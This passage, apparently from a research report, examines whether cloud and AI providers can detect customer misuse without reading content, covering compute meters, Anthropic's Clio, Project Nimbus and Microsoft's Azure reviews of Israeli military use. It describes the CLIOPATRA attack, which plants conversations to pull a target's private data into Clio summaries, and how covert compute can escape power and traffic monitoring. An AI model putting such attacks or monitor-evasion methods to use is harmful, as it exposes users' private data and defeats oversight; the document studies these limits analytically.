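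The meter for a whole data centre detects a rhythm, so it also flags non-training jobs with a similar rhythm. Traffic between chips can help distinguish training from these jobs. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who asks for many GPUs joined by a very fast network probably intends to train a large model. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, in part because chips that train together exchange data in distinctive patterns. However, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that the use of low-precision numbers is unlikely to separate training from inference reliably, because some developers now train large models with them.

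Power readings are even weaker evidence of how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a perfect meter could miss. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, none of which the meter shows. Suppose a declared job could use anywhere from 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours. If it uses 100, hidden work could use another 50 without pushing the total above that range. Dividing this spare energy by the least energy a hidden operation could need gives the maximum number of operations that could escape notice, unless the machine's free time limits it further.

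On Nvidia A100 GPUs, hidden work could in the worst case reach 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. A schedule run as a test hid at least 41%. The upper bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions considered. A provider that had promised not to touch customers' code would need their help to re-run it.

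These methods detect the kind of computation, which is of little use in the case of the phone-call archive. Transcribing, translating and summarising calls is all inference, whether the calls come from a wiretap or a customer helpline. Even a perfect classifier would give the agency and the call centre the same label, so neither would have reason to disguise its work. The researchers mostly wanted to verify limits on training large models, for which the distinction between training and inference matters most.

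Finer distinctions within inference are possible but slow to make. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2026 system called WAVE that told families of inference workloads apart with 87–93% accuracy, but its measurements added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. Even then, knowing a model's family reveals little about what someone is doing with it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open question whether the data that providers already collect could show that an inference workload involves malicious cyber activity.

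Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that use hardware signals to reconstruct users' text by observing which parts of a model are active. A provider that did this would be reading customer content indirectly, so its privacy promises would presumably apply.

### Summaries of conversations with AI models

Software that reads prompts can detect subject matter, and Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a system that does so while hiding individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

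1. A small AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards any group that contains too few accounts or conversations.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
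5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information. Analysts see only what is left.

Clio would probably put the agency's requests to summarise calls in the same group as a call centre's.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics, partly because the models produced evasive text both when writing the test conversations and when summarising them. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49.

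The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of them contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the test found no such information in the group summaries that analysts see. An AI model did the judging and was correct on 98% of 1,237 examples with known answers, so it could have missed an occasional leak.

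Clio's definition of private information covers organisations as well as people, so the ordinary version of Clio is meant to stop Anthropic from learning what a particular customer is doing. Anthropic promises on its privacy page that Clio's insights cover broad patterns and never the behaviour of a specific individual or customer.

For safety investigations, Anthropic removes much of this protection. It keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and can link results to accounts, and a few authorised employees read flagged conversations. This version uncovered a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts suggested their purpose, and employees had to investigate the accounts to confirm it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot determine what a user intends or find a single rare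 case of extreme misuse. It also excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. In a 2026 pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the summaries and counts. The samples came from consumer accounts, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers (API customers connect their own software to the model). A defence contractor would normally be in one of the excluded groups.

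The appendix also warns researchers that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst". If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where there is none. In the 2024 tests on topics, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their group, but Anthropic says this figure does not apply to judgements about behaviour or emotion. It therefore advises against using the summaries to measure how common a harm is. In its account of the pilot, Anthropic says mistakes are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. The teams could practise on a public set of chats where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude data.

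Researchers disagree about how well such systems protect privacy. For the pilot, Anthropic gave a group at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published summaries. The group could not identify anyone but linked one summary to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations designed to draw another user's private information into a summary. They tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, targeting artificial medical chats. When that copy used Claude models and the attacker already knew the target's age, gender and five symptoms, they recovered the diagnosis from 26% of targeted chats in a pool of 1,000 conversations and from 2% in a pool of 100,000. Automated privacy checks missed major leaks.

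Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical because an attacker would not know in advance which period a study would sample, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that users' privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations. Both points seem fair. The risk to an ordinary user is probably tiny, but a defence ministry asked to let a provider summarise its prompts would want a stronger assurance than a low probability of exposure.

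Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. It adds random noise to the calculation so that including or excluding one record barely changes the output. In the standard definition, for any two data sets that differ in one record and any set of possible outputs S,

Pr[output from the first is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from the second is in S] + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the protection. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, one record can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely. In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues describe a system they built at Google that applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. The system adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it selects common keywords, then writes summaries from those keywords. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026),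 Google's researchers used it to study how people generate and edit images. They note that the protection does not depend on an AI model removing every private detail. *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer method with existing ones, including Urania, which it describes as a differentially private version of Clio.

The guarantee makes such a system nearly useless for catching an individual offender. Because one conversation can hardly affect the output, someone reading the output could hardly tell that the conversation took place, even if the user was planning an attack. A customer with many thousands of conversations might shift the totals, but the summary would not identify the customer.

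### Checking programs that release only a verdict

A program inside protected hardware could read all of a customer's content and report only its conclusion. Confidential computing prevents the machine's operator from seeing what the program reads, and attestation produces a signed report that proves which program ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the report also includes a fresh challenge from the inspector, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. The paper applies the technique to an AI system that assesses grant applications.

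*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype for testing AI models. The developer loads the model into the protected hardware, and the auditor loads the test program and questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware runs the test, signs the result and publishes it in a public register. A user can then check that the model answering them is the one that passed. The prototype ran standard tests on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model. The audit shows how a model behaves in a test but not what a customer does with it afterwards, so a customer could still use a model that passed to summarise intercepted calls.

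Checking a customer's work this way is further off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes possible chip functions, from simply counting computation to the most ambitious, "detailed workload verification", which would confirm particular properties of a workload without giving anyone the customer's code or data. Somebody would first have to define those properties precisely enough for a program to test them, which is harder for "unlawful surveillance" than for "uses more than a set amount of computation".

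A checker that could read the phone-call archive could at least identify its subject matter, but it would need information from outside the archive to get closer to establishing its purpose. In principle, it could compare every search with a digitally signed list of court orders and report how many searches had no matching order. The courts or the agency would have to supply the list, and the agency would have to send all its searches through the checker. An agency that the provider was worried about would probably not cooperate.

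Such a checker's results are hard to act on because of the same secrecy that makes it acceptable. If it reported 40 unauthorised searches, the provider could not tell whether these were abuses, clerical errors or a fault in the program. Few companies would cut off a government on that basis, and a customer who appealed would have to show somebody the underlying records.

### Why most flags would be false

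Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 10 are abusive, and a detector catches 99% of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- True flags: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False flags: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 innocent accounts. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3,000 in 100,000 on the much easier question of whether a chip was training a model. Detectors that read the text also make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

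Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged accounts would leave about 10 true flags and 100 false ones, but only if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would usually be related. For example, if one detector misclassifies a call centre's work as interception, the other probably will too.

Narrowing the search works better. If the provider used its business records to pick out 1,000 accounts belonging to governments and their contractors, and all 10 abusers were among them, the original detector would correctly flag about 10 accounts and wrongly flag about 10 others. This depends on knowing who the customers are, and it would miss an agency working through a company that nobody had connected with it.

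Without such narrowing, people have to sort about 10,000 flags. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three employees, which a large provider could easily afford. The bigger problem is that those employees would have to read the content of nearly 10,000 innocent customers, many of whom chose the service because it promised not to do this. Asking the customers instead would clear up many honest misunderstandings, but an abuser could lie. For customers with zero data retention, there might be nothing left to read by the time a reviewer opened the case.

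## Leaked contracts and internal assessments from Project Nimbus

Detecting misuse helps only if the provider is then free to question the customer or suspend the account. According to leaked documents, Google and Amazon gave up most of that freedom in Project Nimbus, a contract they signed with the Israeli state in 2021. Before Google bid, its staff assessed the risks in a report that journalists later obtained. Few other records show as clearly what a provider expected it would be unable to see.

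### A cloud for ministries and the military

Israel's government began Nimbus in early 2019 to move its ministries, security services and army units onto commercial clouds. The finance ministry leads the project, and the Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender* page lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the project's partners. AWS and Google won the tender in April 2021, ahead of Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. When the two winners signed in May, the government announced that the services were for the public sector and the military, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021).

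Press reports usually value the contract at $1.2 billion. Calcalist's *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners of Israel's $1.2 billion milestone cloud* gave that sum (4 billion shekels) as the initial investment in data centres that would keep the government's information inside Israel, so it may be a poor measure of total sales. In May 2025, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* reported an estimate by Google's staff that a data centre built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and to companies such as the drug maker Teva.

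Google has long said that it does not aim Nimbus at secret work, or at military work connected with weapons or intelligence. Its internal reports describe a narrower limit, under which Nimbus would take unclassified work from the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, while a separate contract code-named Natrolite would cover classified work. Google did not answer The Intercept's question about its part in Natrolite. Both descriptions could be true, since an army has plenty of unclassified work, but an unclassified photograph or phone number can still help someone choose a target.

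Nimbus also provides only part of the army's computing. According to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*, the IDF still relied largely on Microsoft's servers in October 2025, and Microsoft had not agreed to similar terms.

### What Google expected before it bid

On 10 December 2020 Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, emailed executives about the coming bid. Google believed the tender was the largest government purchase of public cloud services in the world. If the company won, du Boulay wrote, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the contract unilaterally, and Google would be almost unable to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. The Intercept made the email public four years later in *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*.

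Google's cloud division set out the risks and rewards more fully in a confidential report in January 2021, three months before the award. Its staff expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the services. They noted that Google could not restrict which services and information the government, including the Ministry of Defense and the security service, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the law applying to them, and Israel would have exclusive legal jurisdiction.

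Cloud providers commonly have limited visibility into what customers do on rented machines, but the other terms were unusual. A provider can normally at least decide which services to sell to whom, and Google's staff understood that the company would lose this choice.

The report also warned that Israel could use Google's cloud in ways linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and that this could damage Google's reputation. Google staff recommended that the company secure additional assurances from Israel before going ahead. It is unclear whether Google obtained any. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally after accepting the risks.

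Google had hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, to vet the deal. BSR advised it to withhold machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. This was practical even though Google had little visibility into how customers used its cloud, because it could identify the military's accounts and leave the AI tools out of their catalogue without reading anyone's data. An army unit could still have installed its own models on rented machines, but it couldn't have used Google's ready-made ones. However, the tender terms seem to have ruled out such a restriction, and in 2022 The Intercept reported that Google's full set of cloud AI tools was available to Israeli state customers, including the Ministry of Defense.

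The internal reports describe a "Classified Team" of Google employees, all Israeli nationals with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the company. They would also train with the security agencies and take part in joint drills for specific threats. Google's cloud division did not share information in this way with any other country at the time. The drills suggest that much of the information concerns attacks on the data centres rather than what the army runs in them. But if a team member learned of a troubling use, the secrecy rules might prevent them from telling anyone at Google with the authority to act.

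The January report is good evidence of what Google knew beforehand, because Google staff wrote it for their own executives and had little reason to exaggerate the company's weakness. But it describes what they expected from a tender, and the final contract could have differed. It also covers only Google, and no comparable assessment from Amazon has become public.

### Whose terms of service apply

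Google says publicly that Israeli ministries agree to its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told employees the same in October 2024. But according to The Intercept, a 63-page overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement portal states that Israel has adjusted the companies' service agreements and that only these "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. This is stronger evidence than a leak because the government published the overview. The adjusted terms remain secret, and the finance ministry refused to release them because they are confidential.

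The rules for the Nimbus marketplace, where Israeli agencies get other companies' software hosted by Google, are more explicit. They exclude any restrictions on a service, "including 'permitted use' rules".

A follow-up report that Google's staff drafted after winning the contract may explain how both sides can claim to be right. Staff assumed the government would accept the acceptable-use policy and rated the risk of a breach "relatively low", since a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". They apparently had in mind a policy against computer viruses and sexual imagery. They also noted that wherever Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading most favourable to the customer would prevail. Google's policy could therefore be part of the contract, as the company says, and still be overridden wherever it conflicted with Israel's requirements.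 Confirming this would require the full text of the contract.

### The terms disclosed in October 2025

On 29 October 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation that drew on leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, and on people familiar with the negotiations. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reprints +972's account. The table compares the terms described in that account and in Google's internal reports with the powers that cloud providers normally keep.

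| Power | Usual cloud contract | Nimbus, according to the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ban particular uses | The provider's acceptable-use policy lists them | Israel may use any service as it likes, unless it breaks Israeli law, infringes copyright or resells the technology |
| Limit what a customer stores | The provider can remove forbidden content | Israel may move or create any data it wishes |
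| Suspend a customer | Allowed for a breach of the policy | Forbidden even for a breach of the provider's terms; suspension brings a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties |
| Tighten the rules | The provider can revise some policies during the contract | A change in company policy does not justify a restriction |
| End the relationship | The provider can terminate for breach, or decline to renew | Seven years at first; Israel can extend to as many as 23, and Google has little ability to leave |
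| Obey a foreign court's secrecy order | The provider tells the customer nothing | The provider sends the government a coded payment |

Evidence for the ban on suspending service also comes from outside the leak. Shortly after the contract was awarded in 2021, reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether the companies could ever shut off service to the government. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," the lawyer replied. Officials had worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might pressure the companies into cutting off a customer. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the terms. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some products it was providing to the Israeli military under separate contracts.

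Google and Amazon still run the machines, so their engineers could presumably switch a service off. But the companies have given up the right to do so, at least for anything that Israeli law allows. Switching a service off would be a costly breach of contract, and because the data centres are in Israel, an Israeli court could order the companies to restore it.

A provider that loses control also loses some of its ability to see how customers use its services. Customers answer a provider's questions about suspicious use partly because they could otherwise lose the service. A Nimbus customer could ignore such questions. Even if Google's staff found clear evidence of mass surveillance, they would have to show that it broke Israeli law, and the agency under suspicion would probably have a legal opinion that it did not.

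Israel had understandable reasons for wanting some of this. A state that moves its tax records and benefit payments to a foreign company's cloud needs to be sure the company will not switch them off during a war or a boycott. But a contract could guarantee civilian services and still let the provider withdraw particular AI tools from the military, much as BSR had suggested. According to the leaked documents, the Nimbus contract does not distinguish between the two.

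### Coded payments

A court in another country can order Google or Amazon to hand over a customer's data and forbid them to tell the customer. Israeli officials feared that prosecutors might use such orders to investigate the use of the cloud against Palestinians. The contract therefore provides for "special compensation", which became known as the "winking mechanism".

If an Irish court made Google hand over Israeli data in secret, Google would pay the Israeli government 3,530 shekels, a little over $1,000, within 24 hours of transferring the data. The amount is the country's international dialling code with zeros added until it has four digits, so Ireland's 353 becomes 3530. An official who saw the payment would remove the final zero to identify the country.

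The same rule turns Italy's 39 into 3,900 shekels and the United States' 1 into 1,000. No dialling code begins with another complete code, so each code produces a different amount, but the United States and Canada share a code and would produce the same payment. The payment reveals the country and the approximate date, but not the court, the case or the files.

If a company concludes that the secrecy order forbids even this signal, it must instead pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000. The payment doesn't identify the country, but Israel still learns from it that somebody has obtained its data.

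A court order is one of the few ways an outsider can examine what a customer keeps in the cloud without the customer's consent. A warning would give the customer time to move or delete anything investigators had not yet requested. According to Google's follow-up report, the company would also have to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign governments' requests, and it would have to consult Israel before answering a law enforcement request and, in some cases, get its approval. Google's staff warned that this could lead the company to break foreign court orders or laws.

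Israeli officials acknowledged in the leaked documents that their demands "might collide" with US law and that the companies might have to choose between the contract and their legal obligations. Several former US prosecutors told The Guardian that the payments could violate an American secrecy order. Other experts thought the arrangement was clever and possibly complied with the letter of the law, though not its spirit. No court appears to have ruled on it.

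### How the companies and the ministry replied

Amazon told The Guardian that it had no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". Google said it was false and absurd to imply that it was involved in illegal activity. It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted and repeated that "nothing has changed" about the terms that govern Nimbus. Neither company said whether it had ever made a coded payment. The contract could still contain the clause despite these denials, because either company could have signed it without intending to honour it, or could have believed that a payment does not count as a disclosure.

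The finance ministry said the claim that its suppliers were breaking the law was baseless. In its full reply, which Globes printed, it dismissed the investigation as an anti-Israel narrative and said that more than a hundred cloud suppliers work under Nimbus, all with strict obligations that protect "Israel's vital interests". It declined to discuss the terms because they are confidential, and it did not specifically deny that the companies gave up the right to suspend service.

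In its reply, Amazon also said that AWS respects its customers' privacy and does not discuss its relationship with them without their consent, "or have visibility into their workloads". The claim about visibility fairly summarizes how AWS says it runs rented virtual machines, but it is too broad for AWS as a whole because the company monitors Bedrock for abuse. It also doesn't cover what a customer tells its account manager.

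### The objection from international lawyers

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, reviewed parts of Google's internal report. In the institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025), he argues that Google recognised a risk of rights violations and then accepted terms that left it little ability to find or reduce them. The UN Guiding Principles, the voluntary standard on business and human rights that Google says it follows, expect a company to keep checking for such harm. On this view, a company that knows in advance it will be unable to check has abandoned due diligence before starting work.

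The objection is strong because it does not depend on proving what Israel did with the cloud. Google's staff had identified a particular customer and a particular danger, and their consultant had proposed a precaution that required no monitoring. These facts weaken any reply that Google has a limited view of what its customers do, or that nobody expects it to stop selling cloud services. The case for the contract would be better if Google had obtained the assurances its staff recommended.

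Google's liability is much less certain. Only states have binding human rights obligations under international law, though executives could in theory face prosecution for aiding a crime. In a civil case, a claimant would probably have to show that Google knew or should have known that Israel was using its software to commit serious violations. The January 2021 report would help show that Google knew of the risk, but it could not show that anyone had used the software to commit a violation. There is also almost no precedent for holding a software supplier complicit in a military's crimes. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights told The Intercept that a company must also respond as the risk grows. Google signed the contract more than two years before the war in Gaza began, so a risk that seemed tolerable in 2021 may no longer have been tolerable by 2024.

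In 2025 the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, recommended that shareholders reject a proposal for an independent audit of how the company checks whether customers' military and surveillance uses harm human rights. The board considered its existing oversight sufficient. An outside auditor would have faced the same limits on inspecting Nimbus workloads, but could still have examined which accounts had bought which tools.

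### Evidence of actual use

The leaked terms show what Google and Amazon agreed not to prevent, and Google's reports show what its executives had reason to fear, but neither shows what the army did. Even a customer whose contract permits everything might store only tax returns. Journalists have had to rely on other evidence of the army's actions, mostly from soldiers and from the companies' dealings with their customers.

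In 2024 +972 and Local Call published remarks by the commander of an army computing unit, who credited the big technology companies' cloud and AI services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Several Israeli security sources later told the same outlets that the army had used the infrastructure built for Nimbus extensively. These accounts are first-hand but too general to connect a particular service to a particular operation.

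In February 2026 the Washington Post reported on a former Google employee's complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about a customer support request. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google breached AI policies by helping Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage*, someone using an IDF email address wrote to Google's cloud division in July 2024, asking for help making Gemini, Google's AI model, more reliable at identifying objects such as drones and armoured vehicles. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm described in the complaint as an IDF contractor. The former employee alleged that by helping to analyse drone footage Google had broken its AI principles, which at the time excluded weapons and some surveillance, as The Jerusalem Post also reported. Google disputed this and said the account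 spent too little on AI for any meaningful use.

The complaint is one former employee's allegation, and a request for help does not prove that the tool ever guided an attack. The request still shows how a provider can learn a customer's purpose without opening its files, since the customer explained what it wanted in order to get the software working. Google's defence also relied on the customer's spending, a business record that a provider can check whatever it has promised about privacy.

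The most detailed report about Amazon appeared on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. Early in the war, an army department called Rolling Stone reportedly sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. The department told Amazon about the upload in early 2024. The army reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages taken on 7 October 2023 and people it suspected of terrorism.

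AWS again replied that it had no "visibility" into the workloads customers run in its cloud. This may well be true of the photographs themselves, but Amazon operates Rekognition, so its billing system would normally record which account used the service and how many images it processed. If the documents are accurate, the army had also told Amazon what it planned to do. It then matters which employees received that message and what they did with it, and AWS's reply does not address this.

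ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026), an Israeli news report on the investigation, says that The Guardian's article did not reproduce the documents, and that it was unclear whether the photographs came from the checkpoints where soldiers had photographed displaced people in Gaza. The IDF would not comment on contracts or services related to its operations. AWS denied a further allegation that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices and said customers visit for routine meetings.

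Searching for a kidnapped person and tracking a civilian can involve the same photographs and software, so even full visibility into the project might not have shown whether it broke Amazon's rules. AWS's AI policy forbids unlawful tracking, but under Nimbus the relevant law would be Israel's.

Saunders (2026), in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*, reported that a group of Amazon employees had started internal and public petitions calling for an investigation and an end to sales of facial recognition technology to Israel. Amazon could begin with its own emails and invoices, which it can read without accessing the photographs. If it found a breach of its policies, the terms described in the leaked documents would still forbid it from suspending the service.

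## Microsoft's investigation of Israeli military use of Azure

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender but continued selling to Israel's military under separate contracts. It describes these as ordinary commercial deals on its standard terms, so, unlike Google and Amazon under Nimbus, it kept the right to suspend the customer. Microsoft investigated the Israeli Ministry of Defense twice in 2025. The first review found no breach of its terms. Four months after announcing that result, during the second review, Microsoft withdrew services from a military intelligence unit. Few if any other providers have published as much about how they checked a military customer.

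### Press reports and the first review

In January 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked commercial records from Israel's defense ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, dozens of army units had bought services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The units included an air force unit that manages databases of potential targets and Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. Translation made up about half of the ministry's AI consumption in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. By March 2024, the army was using 64 times as much of Azure's AI services as in the month before the war.

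In February, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that the military's AI use had peaked at nearly 200 times its level in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The two investigations used different baselines, which may explain the gap between their figures. The article also reported that the military's data on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13,600 terabytes by July 2024.

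These figures show rapid growth but not its purpose, which journalists learned from sources. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. Another officer told +972 Magazine that Azure staff had visited an army base to discuss building a surveillance system on Microsoft's cloud.

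The ministry also bought 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft between October 2023 and June 2024, for $10 million. Engineers who help design a system usually have to learn something about what it does, so some Microsoft employees probably knew much more about the ministry's systems than Microsoft's billing system could show.

On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced the result of its first review, which it had conducted internally and with an outside firm hired to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that Azure or Microsoft's AI had harmed people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the acceptable-use policy or the AI code of conduct.

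Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did on government clouds supplied by other companies. The leaked records illustrate the first limit, since about a third of the purchases in them were for air-gapped systems. But neither limit applied to data that the military kept on Azure itself, and Microsoft did not explain how the reviewers had checked what the ministry was doing there.

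Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, reported that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report. The company did not answer when asked whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military. Outsiders therefore could not judge how thorough the search was.

In the same statement, Microsoft described supervising the customer more closely in another case. In the weeks after 7 October, it gave Israel emergency help outside the normal contracts to find hostages. It approved some requests and refused others, so its staff must have known at least roughly what each request was for. They learned this by asking in advance, so they did not need to read the customer's stored data.

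### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. They had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects, while Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Several Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

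Yossi Sariel, who then led the unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit later designed a separate area for the unit within Azure. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel.

The reporters converted the size of the Dutch data into roughly 200 million hours of audio, rather than counting recordings. Their figure implies audio stored at about 128 kilobits per second. At the standard telephone rate of 64 kilobits per second, the same space would hold about 400 million hours. The reporters also could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, since many other units used Azure. The documents are good evidence of how much military data there was and where it was stored, but the evidence that much of it consisted of civilians'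 calls comes mainly from interviews.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it searched the archive for one. Others said the system had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

How much Microsoft knew is disputed. The Guardian reported that the unit had told the company it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. An intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the project was. But it did tell them that it had run out of server space and that the files were audio, which the source said made it "pretty clear" what the project was.

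Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. Both accounts could be partly true, because staff in Israel may have guessed something that those at headquarters did not know. The IDF denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the defence ministry with cloud services and language translation.

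### A search of business records

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, saying that The Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations". It hired Covington & Burling, an American law firm, which directed an outside technical consultancy.

Brad Smith told employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the reviewers had worked from the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages. He said they had not looked at customer content. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that no one at Microsoft, Covington or any technical firm ever opened the ministry's content.

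Bills and usage totals could show how much data the ministry stored and where, but not what the files contained. Emails could show what the ministry's officers had told Microsoft's engineers about the files, if anyone had written it down.

The review found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Covington's work continued after September, and Microsoft later said that the factual findings had not changed. The company did not say which parts of the reporting it could not support. It also did not say that it had found recordings of civilians, or formally declare that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

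Microsoft nevertheless disabled the services. It gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms, but has not said how the ministry responded. This is a practical way for a provider to enforce its terms without reading customer content. The provider looks for circumstantial evidence, asks the customer to explain it and withdraws the service if it does not get a good explanation. An innocent customer with secrets to protect might also refuse to explain, so the method can produce wrongful suspensions.

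Neither Smith nor the June 2026 summary mentions abuse monitoring as a source of evidence, although the army had been buying GPT-4 through Azure since August 2023. The monitoring may never have flagged anything, because requests to translate or summarise calls look ordinary.

### Why the second review found more

Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments explain why the company could not determine for itself what the recordings were or how the army used them, but they do not fully explain the May result, because the second review kept the same commitments and still found evidence. The unit had been using Azure since 2022, so at least some of the relevant records must have existed during the first review.

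The August report added a specific allegation about one unit, one kind of data and particular data centres. A reviewer with that information can go straight to the unit's Dutch storage accounts and the emails of the engineers who set them up. In May, the central question was whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, and the customer was a ministry with dozens of units on Azure, most of whose bills would have looked normal for an army at war.

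But the first reviewers also had leads. By the end of February 2025, journalists had named Unit 8200 as an Azure customer, described visits by Azure staff to discuss a surveillance system, and reported that the army was transcribing communications intercepted through mass surveillance. An investigator could have started by asking what Unit 8200 was storing and which Microsoft engineers worked with it, but Microsoft has not said whether anyone did.

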